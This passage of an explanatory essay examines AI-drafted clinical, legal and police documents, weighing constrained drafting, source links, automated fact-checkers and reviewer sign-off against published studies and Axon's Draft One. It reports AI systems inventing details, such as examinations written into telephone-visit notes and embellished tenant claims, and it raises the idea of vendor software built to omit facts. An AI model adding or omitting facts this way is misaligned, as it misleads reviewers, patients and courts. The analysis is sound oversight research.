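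The proposal also lets the draft use findings that are "confirmed or evidence-linked", and the evidence can include the output of other AI models. So a finding that software marked on an image might enter the draft before the radiologist had agreed with it. The radiologist would still review the report, but for that finding the process would be ordinary draft-and-review.

### Systems that ask for missing facts

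A third design starts from a list of what the document must contain. The system compares the user's information with the list, asks about anything missing, and writes only after it has the answers. If our radiologist forgot to dictate the nodule's size, the system would ask for it, leaving no gap for the model to fill with a plausible number. The rib fracture would still go unreported unless the list included bones. If it did, the radiologist might check the scan again when asked about them.

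Lauritsen and Westermann have in mind people without lawyers. In Washington State, an online questionnaire for people seeking a court order against domestic violence includes a large empty box for their account of what happened, and most get little help in filling it. A chat program could ask what the account still lacks. The researchers tested whether a model could do the underlying work, using a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. (They presented the experiment at a 2025 workshop.)

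The researchers wrote instructions for three documents: part of a tenant's claim about a problem in an apartment, a contract for the sale of goods, and an employment contract based on a simplified commercial template with five fields to fill. For each document, they wrote five flawed texts, most of them missing some required fact, and noted the flaws. The model received the instructions and a flawed text and had to return one question per flaw, without asking for anything the instructions did not require. The researchers answered the questions themselves, and the model then wrote a corrected document from the flawed text and the answers.

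| Document | Questions covered every missing fact | Final text followed the instructions | Final text free of invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's claim | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sale contract | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Employment contract | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The model was good at finding gaps. Its questions often went further than its instructions allowed, covering not just whether the tenant had contacted the landlord but also how, and whether the landlord had replied. A lawyer might welcome those questions, but others were less useful. In two of the tenant cases, some were requests for the user to correct the text or confirm a spelling, although the model was about to rewrite the text itself.

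The employment contract went worst because its wording was supposed to stay fixed. The model asked for the start date and the number of seminar days, neither of which was a field, and then frequently used the answers to alter the surrounding text. In one case it also mishandled the rule for including the section on seminars. Older template software copies fixed wording without changing it. Newer models may follow a template more closely, but a designer who needs certain clauses intact has no reason to let any model retype them. Lauritsen and Westermann suggest a system like Dallma for such cases.

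The perfect scores for invented facts depend on a generous definition, which counted only entirely new facts and accepted details that seemed to follow from what the user had said. When a tenant wrote that a leak had ruined a computer, the model called the computer essential to the tenant's personal and professional activities, and added financial loss and significant inconvenience. The tenant hadn't said what the computer was for, which could matter in a claim for damages.

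A contract they print in full contains a similar problem. The seller had written only that Reed Thomas was buying a car and would collect it on December 20, 2024. The model asked about the car, the price, the seller's name and liability for defects, but not the date of sale. Its contract then gave December 20 as the date of sale. This appears to be the one case in which the researchers say the model missed that sale and delivery can fall on different days. They still scored it as free of invented facts. (It may also be the contract marked down for not following the instructions, although their discussion says that all five contained every required element.)

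The wording of a question can also influence the answer. An applicant who hears "Did he threaten you with a weapon?" may give a different account from one who hears "What happened next?" Lauritsen and Westermann expect critics to call such help "coaching the witness", and they want designers to limit how suggestive the questions are.

### Rules, tests and escalation

A fourth design surrounds the model with checks. Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, built one that writes medication instructions for patients, including people with cognitive disabilities or low vision. It works in six stages:

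1. Designers turn evidence about users' needs into numbered requirements and rules.
2. A language model writes the instructions within a fixed structure.
3. Automatic tests score how readable the text is, how close its meaning is to the source, and whether its facts agree with the source.
4. Text that fails a test, seems uncertain or contains safety-critical passages goes to a person before release.
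5. That person approves, edits or rejects it and records the reasons.
6. Supervisors watch for patterns in the failures and adjust the rules, prompts and thresholds.

A dose that contradicts the patient's medication record would trigger a review, as would a missing safety warning. Jerry and colleagues treat the test scores as warnings rather than final judgments, because a text can score well and still confuse its reader. But they don't want people to have to review everything, so a text can go out without human review if it passes the tests and contains nothing the system classes as safety-critical.

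For our scan, the pipeline might write to the patient: "The small spot in your right lung has not changed. Your heart is slightly enlarged. There is no fluid around your lungs." If the draft said "left lung", it would contradict a confirmed finding, and the tests should catch it. They might not catch "Your heart is slightly enlarged, which is common at your age", which stays close to the source but adds a reassurance that nobody gave. None of the tests would catch the missing fracture, because they compare the letter with the radiologist's findings, and the fracture is in neither.

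Simple rules may handle much of the routine work. *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026) describes software that sorts the sentences of radiology reports using fixed text patterns first, then language models for the rest. In reports by four radiologists, the patterns alone handled 73% to 83% of sentences. The share would probably be lower for drafting, because writing new sentences is harder than sorting existing ones.

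### What users have tested

Most of these designs have little or no evidence from users. Kazemzadeh and Naderi report no clinical results. Jerry and colleagues have a working system but no user study, and no tenant or seller took part in the legal experiment. *A demonstration of a semi structured legal reasoning framework* later presented Dallma but did not report a trial of it.

Templates are the exception. Khoobi and colleagues had six trainee radiologists and two medical students report on the same 35 chest X-rays in three ways. The readers first typed reports in their own words, then filled in a form with eight graded fields, and finally corrected a form that an AI model had already filled in. The researchers measured how closely the results agreed with the majority view of six experienced radiologists, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

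| Way of reporting | Average time per X-ray | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 88 s | 0.58 |
| Empty form | 37 s | 0.60 |
| Form filled in by AI, then corrected | 25 s | 0.71 |
| AI alone | not applicable | 0.81 |

The empty form, where the human sets the content, saved a lot of time but barely changed accuracy. Accuracy improved only when the AI went first, which is the opposite of what this view recommends. The readers' corrections also reduced the AI's agreement with the experts. The researchers had described the AI as a work in progress, and six of the eight readers said they had little trust in it, so the readers may have overruled it too readily.

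This result has several limitations. The readers were still in training, so it doesn't show how well specialists would do. The AI had learned from the same hospital's X-rays, and the experts graded the images on the same kind of form, which may have favoured the model. Everyone also used the three methods in the same order on the same images, at least two weeks apart, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

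### Objections and replies

Many professionals expect steering to slow them down. The Aachen form saved time, but its readers typed their free-text reports, and many radiologists dictate. The form also left out sections for bones and soft tissue that the hospital's clinical version includes. In *A novel reporting workflow for automated integration of artificial intelligence results* (2024), Jorg, Halfmann and colleagues found no difference in reporting time on 60 chest X-rays, with 85.8 seconds for free text and 85.6 for a template. Raters judged the template reports more complete and correct. When AI filled in the template first, the time fell to 66.8 seconds, with no significant change in quality.

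So a short form doesn't have to slow anyone down. A long consultation is harder to reduce to fields, and Kazemzadeh and Naderi acknowledge that structured reporting can fail when it demands too much manual entry or interrupts dictation. They propose having software extract the entries from ordinary speech, but the radiologist would then have another machine output to check. Writing a full note before seeing the AI's, as the Yale students did, can save little, if any, time.

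A compromise is to let the expert write while software suggests the next few words. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (2026), three radiologists reported on 50 chest X-rays with and without such suggestions, which they could accept, change or reject. Suggestions cut average writing time by 7.8%, which could be due to chance, and by 18.3% on complex reports, where chance is a less likely explanation. Report quality stayed about the same. The study mainly shows that the method is workable, because it included only three radiologists and their time savings varied a lot.

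Another objection is that a constrained system will write up a wrong input. If the radiologist says "left" when the nodule is on the right, all four designs can produce a fluent report about the left lung. Automatic checks can catch the mistake only when it conflicts with something else, such as the previous scan. Supporters can reply that an ambient scribe also depends on what the doctor says, and adds errors of its own. Stored entries also show whether the expert or the software supplied a wrong fact, which matters when someone has to be held responsible for the error.

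A harder objection to answer is that a constrained system can't raise what the expert overlooked. If the software may write only what the radiologist has confirmed, it will never mention a rib fracture the radiologist missed. The Stanford draft alerted a doctor to a patient's anaemia only because the software had read the record itself. Forms may even make oversights more likely. In an eye-tracking study in Aachen, readers using a form concentrated on the areas it covered and tended to look less at the tops of the lungs and at structures outside the heart and lungs.

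One answer is to have the radiologist commit to a set of findings before the software shows any findings they did not list. The radiologist still has to form an independent judgment, and the software may catch a fracture they missed. Khoobi and colleagues mention this second-reader arrangement as a subject for future studies, since in their experiment the AI's answers were on the form from the start. It would also take longer than correcting a finished draft.

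Finally, wording is harder to separate from content than this view assumes. Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025), in *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, give the example of swapping "will" and "shall", which can have significant implications in a legal document. Similarly, the model was given every fact it needed about the tenant's computer, but its word "essential" changed the strength of the claim. Swoopes and colleagues argue that users need to notice when an AI system has made a choice that matters, and need enough context to judge it. So experts who have supplied every fact still have to read the draft, and they need a way to see where its wording goes beyond what they supplied.

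## The case for drafts that can be checked line by line

A reader has to compare a draft with the facts to tell where its wording goes beyond them. Supporters of source links think how easy that comparison is matters more than how much the expert steered the draft. A doctor will probably check a sentence if it takes two seconds, even if the software chose all the content, but she will probably just trust it if checking means searching forty pages of notes.

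Skitka's finding that students stopped favouring the computer once they saw the gauge reading beside its advice gives this view some support.

A typical AI answer tested in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) made 28 clinical claims. By a rough estimate, checking them all by hand against PubMed, a database of medical research, would take about 70 minutes. The developers estimate that their system, which links claims to the papers behind them, cuts this time by 50% to 64%. That would still leave 25 to 35 minutes, which is longer than many consultations.

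### From a cited document to the recording

Suppose the note for the dizzy patient says "Amlodipine reduced to 5 mg." Designers can show where that statement came from in at least four ways, from coarse to fine:

- A cited document names the source, such as the transcript of the visit, and leaves the reader to find the right place in it.
- A linked passage opens the transcript at the relevant lines and highlights them.
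- A verbatim quotation prints the doctor's words next to the statement, so the reader doesn't have to open anything.
- A recording or chart beside the sentence lets the reader hear the doctor give the dose, or see the blood-pressure readings behind the decision.

A recording can also expose mistakes in the transcript. If speech recognition turned "fifteen" into "fifty", a quotation from the transcript would confirm the wrong number.

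All four should help most against invented content. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, report that two of the three commercial scribes they audited wrote physical examinations into notes of telephone consultations by turning the patient's history into examination findings. A reader who clicked on one of these findings would be taken to the patient's own words and find no examination there.

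Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, tested a design in which clicking on a sentence in an AI-written summary opened the original note, scrolled to the best-matching sentence and highlighted it. The 46 doctors and medical students who tried it on invented patients gave it an average usability score of 86 out of 100. Some said that with ordinary citations they had to scroll through a whole note to find the evidence. Hartman works for Abstractive Health, which makes such a tool. The test measured only usability, not whether people who click catch more errors or whether links change what doctors decide.

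The software compared each summary sentence with every sentence in the note and linked it to only the most similar one, labelling the match "verified" if the similarity was high enough. But similar sentences can contradict each other, as "chest pain" and "no chest pain" do. A summary sentence that combined facts from several places in a note also got only one link, so the reader might see evidence for only part of it.

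A short passage can also mislead because it leaves out context. The doctor in our example first proposed 2.5 mg and then settled on 5 mg. If the draft gave the dose as 2.5 mg, a link to her first proposal would seem to confirm that dose.

A different weakness of charts is that people may read them to confirm the text. In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026), many health professionals read the AI summary first and then checked particular graphs against it. One said that knowing the summary made their eyes "more focused on confirming it". This saves effort, but readers may overlook a trend that the summary doesn't mention.

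### Facts with nothing to click

None of these designs reveals missing content, because every link starts from a sentence in the draft. If the note leaves out that the dizziness comes on when the patient stands, there is no sentence to click, even if every link in the note is correct.

*Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes an example from an online discussion among doctors. A clinician in a rehabilitation unit had received an AI-written discharge summary that listed the patient's new medications but didn't explain why the hospital had chosen an unusual combination of painkillers or record whether the patient had had a seizure. The clinician already knew the medication list was accurate, and linking each drug to the medication record would only have confirmed that.

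*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations in 147 AI-written chart summaries. Source links therefore help with the rarer problem, hallucinations, though these seem more dangerous on average than omissions.

### How often exact quotations are enough

A quotation makes a claim quick to check only if it covers the whole claim. In *Verifiable by Construction* (September 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested how often quotations do. They gave fourteen language models 222 invented clinical questions and relevant sections from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Each model had to answer in short prose and attach an exact quotation to every clinical claim.

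The researchers then checked whether each claim had a quotation, whether the quotation appeared in the guideline section, and whether the quotation alone supported every part of the claim. Software ran the first two checks, and a language model ran the third. On a sample of 70 cases, that model's judgments closely matched those of two of the researchers. This table gives results for seven of the fourteen models.

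| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims their quotations fully supported | Claims fully supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

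Most models could copy text accurately, but their quotations often left part of the claim unsupported. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy. Its quotation covered the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but not the twelfth week. A doctor skimming the answer could easily assume that the timing came from the guideline too.

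Only two of about 7,000 claims with genuine quotations contradicted their own quotation. The last column of the table shows that the missing evidence was usually in the sections the model had already read. When the researchers searched those sections again for evidence to support claims with incomplete quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. So the model had mostly not made these details up, but readers would have to find the evidence themselves. Claude Opus 5 wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, and longer sentences are harder to support in full, but it did worse even on sentences of similar length. Explicitly telling the models to support every point helped most of them but did not close the gap.

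These questions were relatively easy, since the researchers built them from the guidelines and supplied the text. A patient's record is messier, so the rates may be lower there. A fully supported claim can also be false, because the source may be out of date. *Detecting Citation Veneer in Guideline-Grounded Clinical and Public Health Large Language Model* uses the term "citation veneer" for answers that look well sourced but contain wrong or poorly supported content.

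### Charts beside the text

*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that drafts reports on how well patients with conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes are keeping up with treatment. Each section covers what happened, why it matters and what to do next, with charts of the patient's readings beside the sentences they support. The software also flags missing data in the draft.

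Three physicians reviewed 24 of these reports and scored them from 1 to 10, where 5 meant as good as the reports they wrote by hand. The average across twelve questions was 4.86. The physicians estimated that they changed about 8.3% of the content. They raised one minor concern, which they corrected, and no serious ones. But they didn't feel the software saved them time, and scored it 4.79 on that question.

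Zhang, Yu and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox". The physician is responsible for the whole draft and so must verify all of it, however accurate it is and however easy the charts make it to check. They propose tools that would let physicians verify selectively, and changes to law and insurance.

The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it by comparing the reports with a version that had no charts or one the physicians weren't responsible for. The researchers say the charts made section-by-section checking effective, but the score for finding information was 5.08, barely above the physicians' usual method. Quick checks should also save time for someone who checks everything, since thirty five-second checks take less time than thirty one-minute checks. Perhaps the physicians spent most of their time deciding whether the advice was right, which charts can't show.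 Treatment recommendations did get the lowest of the twelve scores, at 4.42.

### Splitting a draft into claims

If a person has to verify everything, software could do some of the checking first. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, built a system that compares a text with the patient's record in three steps:

1. A language model splits the text into single claims, such as "The patient had a history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease."
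2. A search tool finds the facts in the record that seem most relevant to each claim, up to 50 in the best versions.
3. A language model reads the claim and those facts, labels the claim "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", and gives a reason.

In one example, an AI-written summary described a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact labelled 27 of the summary's 30 claims as supported. One of the other three was that doctors had given the man a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, the tube was for a procedure, so VeriFact labelled the claim "not supported". A tired reader could easily miss the discrepancy, because the patient did have both septic shock and a breathing tube.

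To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority view, with further review of difficult cases, became the reference answer. For AI-written summaries, VeriFact's labels matched the reference answers for 88.8% of single claims and 92.7% of whole sentences. Clinicians agreed with each other on 88.5% of claims and 84.7% of sentences.

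Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact may check facts better than the average clinician. But they compared VeriFact with a majority view and the clinicians with one another. A majority view is steadier than one clinician's judgment, so an individual clinician might also have scored higher against it. High agreement was also easier to reach because most claims in the AI-written summaries were true. If 90 of 100 claims are true, a checker that approves everything will agree with the reference 90% of the time without catching any errors.

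VeriFact also treats the record as true, so an old mistake that someone copied forward can count as support. Splitting a text into claims can create errors too. One summary listed several tests and then several conditions they had ruled out, and VeriFact extracted the claim that a heart ultrasound had found no infection around the eye.

Agreement was lower on summaries written by people, at 79.2% for single claims even after Chung and colleagues merged the two negative labels. The people who wrote those summaries had known things that weren't in the record. The same could happen when a doctor adds something to a draft from memory. An ambient scribe's note would pose a similar problem, because much of what a patient says during a visit isn't in the record yet.

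### The same verdict on right and wrong notes

In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (August 2026), Zhang and Beheshti used pairs of notes that differ in a single sentence, which is right in one note and wrong in the other. A model reads each note separately and decides whether it contains a medical error. The both-correct rate is the share of pairs in which the model flags the note with the error and clears the other, so a model that gives every note the same verdict scores zero.

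Two invented notes describe a patient with an underactive thyroid. One prescribes levothyroxine, which replaces the missing hormone. The other prescribes methimazole, which would suppress the thyroid further. A checker that flags both notes has caught the error, but it hasn't distinguished the wrong prescription from the right one. On 100 such pairs, three invented checkers would score as follows.

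| Invented checker | Wrong notes flagged | Right notes cleared | Both-correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every note | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Flips a coin for each note | About 50 | About 50 | About 25% |
| Usually right, with unrelated mistakes on the two notes | 80 | 70 | About 56% |

Zhang and Beheshti tested 15 models with downloadable weights on notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. Thirteen averaged below 25%, and the best reached 28.0%. On the largest set of pairs, the three models with the highest F1, a common accuracy score, had the lowest both-correct rates, between 4.5% and 5.9%. A hospital that chose a checker by F1 could therefore end up with one of the worst.

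The models often found the right place in the text. Their most common mistake was to flag both the incorrect note and its corrected version. When they did this on the largest set, they had usually pointed to the sentence with the error in the incorrect note (70% of cases, on average). In 38% of cases, they also pointed to the corrected sentence in the other note. So a highlighted sentence may show the reader where to look without being much evidence of an error.

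VeriFact wouldn't necessarily fail in the same way. Zhang and Beheshti's models had no record to consult, so they had to judge the medicine from the note alone. They were also fairly small, with at most 70 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which the researchers ran only on the largest set, scored 42.3%. Fox and colleagues found that another proprietary model caught 51.3% of the errors in similar notes, at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of the correct notes. Still, VeriFact's agreement figures don't measure how well it would separate a true claim from a nearly identical false one.

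### Rules and a second model in radiology

In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026), Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues ran a simulation in October 2026 to measure how many errors automatic checks prevent. Six AI agents, which can open documents and write to a record on their own, worked through 48 invented cases. One task was to record whether anyone had communicated an urgent finding. Forty-three of the cases also had a version with a misleading document, such as a transfer letter that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

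The researchers compared three levels of checking. The first covered only basics such as permissions and patient identity. The second added 11 fixed rules, such as requiring that a cited report exist and be current. The third added a language model to look for problems such as "possible" becoming "definite" or "no" being dropped from a finding.

Agents made at least one serious error in 19.4% of runs with the basic checks, 16.7% with the rules and 13.2% with the rules and the model. Chance could explain the first drop but is less likely to explain the second. Together, the rules and the model prevented about a third of the serious errors. The researchers didn't test the model without the rules, so they can't say which works better alone.

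The checks also raised many false alarms. With both in place, 404 of the 595 actions they blocked would have been fine. An agent can revise a blocked entry in seconds, but a doctor who got about two false alarms for every real one might start to ignore the checks.

In the misleading cases, 17.4% of runs ended with a serious error despite both checks. The agents had usually read the misleading document, and they cited it as the source for 58% of the seriously wrong statements they wrote in these cases. A radiologist who clicked on one of these statements would find a real document that agreed with it. A stronger checking model didn't reduce errors for the two agents the researchers tried it with. To catch such errors, a checker or reader has to compare sources with each other, but a source link usually shows only one.

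### Automatic checks for missing facts

Fox and colleagues tested whether models can find omissions if they have both the transcript and the note. They started with accurate notes and either removed a fact or added or altered one. They then had a model score each note in eight different ways. It scored the damaged note below the original in 79% to 94% of pairs when the damage was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. (They counted ties as half, so 50% is no better than a coin flip.)

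Asking "Is anything missing?" gives the model no particular text to examine. Results improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods caught 36.9% of notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones. This method is useful, but a doctor who relied on it alone would miss nearly two thirds of the incomplete notes.

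Lin and colleagues trained their system on 5,000 past hospital stays to predict which sentences in a record a doctor would use in a summary. It then checks whether the AI's draft covers the 100 most important ones. Two clinicians reviewed up to ten suggested omissions for each of 25 stays, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary. The average was 3.3 for a rival method that used a language model to judge importance. A system trained on doctors' summaries may also learn to leave out what doctors habitually omit.

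### Do automatic checks replace reading?

Automatic flags could direct a reviewer's attention to the worst sentences, or they could make unflagged sentences look safe. The most direct evidence comes from a small experiment by Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*. Their software marks statements in a summary that may lack support, and sentences in the source that the summary may have missed. Three clinicians completed 75 reviews, about half with the software, and highlighted important facts missing from each summary. Another language model supplied the reference list of omissions.

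| What found the omission | Share of omissions found |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without the software | 50.4% |
| The software's flags alone | 56.7% |
| Clinicians with the software, counting only their own highlights | 60.3% |
| Clinicians with the software, counting highlights and flags | 79.0% |

The flags worked well alongside reading but would have been a poor replacement for it. If the clinicians had relied on the flags alone, they would have found only slightly more omissions than they did unaided. They seem to have kept searching, since they found about half of the omissions the software failed to flag, which is close to their overall rate without it. But they knew their task was to find omissions, and a doctor signing notes at the end of a clinic may be less thorough.

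The software didn't save time either. Reviews took 11.3 minutes with it and 11.4 without. On long hospital records, it had to mark 62% to 66% of the source sentences to meet its target for catching omissions, so a reader would still have to read most of the record.

The 79.0% also counts every correct flag as a success, whether or not the clinician acted on it. The increase in the clinicians' own highlights, from 50.4% to 60.3%, could be due to chance. An automatic assessment found that editing reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without the software. Clinicians also edited unsupported sentences about equally often whether or not the software had flagged them. So the flags showed clinicians more errors, but there is no sign that the finished summaries were better.

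Bedi and colleagues didn't measure over-reliance, which they list as a subject for future work. One direct way to test for it would be to plant errors that the software misses, then compare how often reviewers catch them with and without its flags.

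## The case against relying on a reviewer's signature

Someone still has to sign an AI-drafted document, however many links and warnings come with it. Critics think institutions expect too much of that signature. It settles who takes the blame if the text is wrong, but it doesn't make errors easier to find. A hospital or police force that answers every doubt about its software with "a human reviews it" may have made someone responsible for errors without getting much better at catching them.

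Police reports are the main example here because a report can decide whether a court holds someone in custody and because public records show in unusual detail how the leading software works.

### The burden of reviewing

Ohde, Rost and Overgaard discuss the burden of reviewing AI-written text in *NEJM AI*. Better software can make that burden harder to justify. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful check takes two minutes per note. If 5% of drafts contain a serious error, a doctor spends an average of 40 minutes checking for each bad draft. If the vendor cuts the error rate to 0.5%, that rises to 400 minutes, or most of a working day. A patient whose note has the wrong dose still needs the check just as much, but the doctor now spends nearly all of that time reading notes that have no serious error.

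Hospitals also tend to buy this software to save time. If managers fill that time with extra appointments, a doctor who checks every line will run late and one who skims will finish on time, but nobody could tell them apart by their signatures. The doctor is still held responsible for the result, even though the hospital chose the software and set the workload.

Senior doctors sign trainees' summaries under similar pressure, but they can ask a trainee where a sentence came from, and they learn over time which trainees need closer checking. A trainee, unlike software, can also share the blame for a bad summary.

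### How body-camera audio becomes a police report

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how its software turns a recording into a report. When an officer stops recording, the audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it. About five minutes later, the officer can ask for a draft. The officer selects one or more recordings, enters the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and picks a length between about 200 and 800 words. The software then uses the transcript to suggest details to add, and the officer can type or dictate them or skip the step. A language model then writes the report, by default in the first person, as if the officer had written it. A department can also let officers generate a draft without a recording, from what they type or dictate.

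The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that investigated Axon's Draft One in 2025, points out that the software uses the audio and ignores the video. If a suspect hands over a knife, the draft will leave it out unless someone mentions it. Axon therefore advises officers to describe aloud what they see and to repeat what people tell them.

In Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026), Mike Collier, assistant police chief in Portage, Michigan, says that officers now voice their observations on arrival and that this makes reports more accurate. It probably makes them fuller. But if an officer says "he's reaching for something" during a traffic stop, the draft can repeat it and the transcript will support it, even if the video shows the driver reaching for his licence.

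After dealing with the gaps marked in the draft, the officer signs a statement. In Axon's standard wording, the officer affirms that they have reviewed the report in detail, believe it accurately represents their recollection, and are willing to testify to its accuracy.

In a well-known error in Heber City, Utah, the software picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background and wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. A police sergeant told FOX 13 News, which Techdirt quotes, that this was when the department learned the importance of correcting AI-written reports. Only a very inattentive officer would sign that sentence. If a crime drama had been playing instead, the software might have added a threat or a confession, which would be much harder to spot.

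### Memory and the vendor's interests

The ACLU opposes AI-drafted police reports altogether. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, recalls that the organization warned in a 2024 white paper that the software could distort officers' accounts of an incident. Part of the concern is that officers have to recall the scene before writing a report unaided, but if they start with a fluent draft, they may later be unable to separate what they remember from what they read.

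If that happens, Axon's statement offers little protection, because it relies on the officer comparing the report with their recollection. An officer who now remembers the draft's mistake as fact can sign honestly. Defence lawyers would then face a witness who sincerely remembers something that didn't happen.

Unaided memory is unreliable too, and a draft based on a recording may include something the officer had forgotten. Officers could record their own account before they see any draft, which would keep a record of what they remembered on their own and still let the draft fill gaps. Draft One lets officers dictate details first, but Axon doesn't store the dictation, so a court can't compare the officer's first account with the finished report.

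Stanley has more recently argued that the companies selling this software have an interest in what the reports contain. Axon also makes Taser weapons, and reports often describe how officers used them. Its rival Motorola Solutions sells report-writing software and also sells licence-plate readers, which it acquired when it bought a company called Vigilant in 2019. Vigilant's training slides had recommended that officers leave its plate readers out of reports where possible. A vendor could now design its software to make the same omission, and a reviewing officer might never notice, because nothing in the finished report would look wrong.

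Stanley doubts that any company does this yet. The Vigilant slides show that a vendor once had the motive, but they aren't evidence of how current drafting software behaves. In principle, an outside group could test for it fairly simply by running many recordings of Taser incidents through the software and counting how often the drafts omit or soften the details. But a department that keeps only finished reports couldn't run that test on its own past cases.

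### Safeguards a department can switch off

Axon offers several features that make it harder to submit a report without reading it. Departments control most of them.

| Safeguard | How it works | What the department can change |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | The software adds absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them | Optional |
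| Minimum editing | The officer has to change 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words | Optional, and can be a warning that officers may ignore |
| Limits on use | The software refuses to draft reports for certain incidents or charges | Blocks felonies and arrests by default, but the department can allow both |
| Printed disclosure | A header or footer can state that AI drafted the report | Optional, and officers can delete it |
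| Signed statement | The officer types their name before submitting the report | Required, but the department can rewrite it |

Planted errors show whether an officer has looked at the text, but an officer can spot a planted squirrel without comparing the draft with the recording. The editing requirement is even easier to satisfy without checking, because moving or deleting words counts as a change. With a 400-word draft and a 10% minimum, an officer can delete one accurate 40-word paragraph and submit the rest untouched. The requirement also forces an officer with an accurate draft to change words that were already right.

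Officers who paste their reports into another company's records system can also copy up to half the draft, up to 250 characters at a time, before the software requires them to sign. By default, people in a newly created user role can read transcripts but can't view footage, so they could generate a draft without being able to watch the incident. A department can change that setting if someone knows about it.

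Safeguards can fail even when they are switched on. EFF found that Axon had told the police department in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that at least three times let officers bypass its protections.

### What Draft One stores and deletes

When EFF published its investigation in July 2025, Draft One saved neither its first draft nor any later version. If an officer used a different records system, the draft disappeared once they copied the text into that system and closed the window. An Axon product manager said at a public discussion that "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", because the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors.

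Another Axon executive argued that nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report typed in a word processor. EFF replies that such a report has one author, while a Draft One report starts with text from a company's software. Without the first draft, nobody can prove which words came from the officer and which from the software. In a later article, EFF writes that if an officer's testimony in court contradicts the report, the officer could say that the AI wrote that part, and the other side would struggle to disprove it.

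Some departments couldn't list the reports that AI had drafted. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to search for them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the words "Draft One".

Axon has since changed some of this. Its 2026 guide describes a report that lists Draft One use across a whole department, and a setting, scheduled for release in December 2025, that keeps the draft as it stood before the officer began editing, but not the edited versions. The setting is off by default, which Axon says is to avoid storing drafts before a department has updated its own policies. EFF's description of vanishing first drafts is therefore still accurate only for departments that leave the setting off.

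### The laws in Utah and California

The first of these laws, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), took effect on May 7, 2025. It requires a report written wholly or partly by AI to include a disclaimer, and requires the report's author to certify that they read and reviewed it for accuracy. Police agencies must also have a written policy on generative AI, but they don't have to keep drafts. The law therefore relies mainly on another certification from officers, who already sign a similar one in Draft One.

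California's goes further. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 10, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Police1. The California Legislature's *Penal Code section 13663* requires agencies to have a policy under which:

- the report names every AI program used and states prominently that AI wrote all or part of it;
- the officer signs to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct.

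For as long as the agency keeps the official report, it must also keep the first draft and an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage the report came from. Under the law, a draft is not an officer's statement, presumably so that lawyers can't hold an officer to a mistake the officer corrected.

Public defenders supported the law. Their association's executive director, Kate Chatfield, argued in a California State Senate press release that due process requires transparency and that police narratives too often become the default truth. Keeping the first draft lets the defence compare it with the final report, but doesn't ensure that anyone does so before a case reaches court.

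Utah considered making agencies publish more about the safeguards. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have made each agency state publicly which settings it required, which it didn't use and which its employees could turn off. The Senate passed the bill 28–0 in February 2026. FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) shows that the bill was returned from the House and filed in March, but doesn't show that the House passed it. The bill wouldn't have barred a report from court even if the agency had broken the rules.

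### Who wrote a disputed sentence

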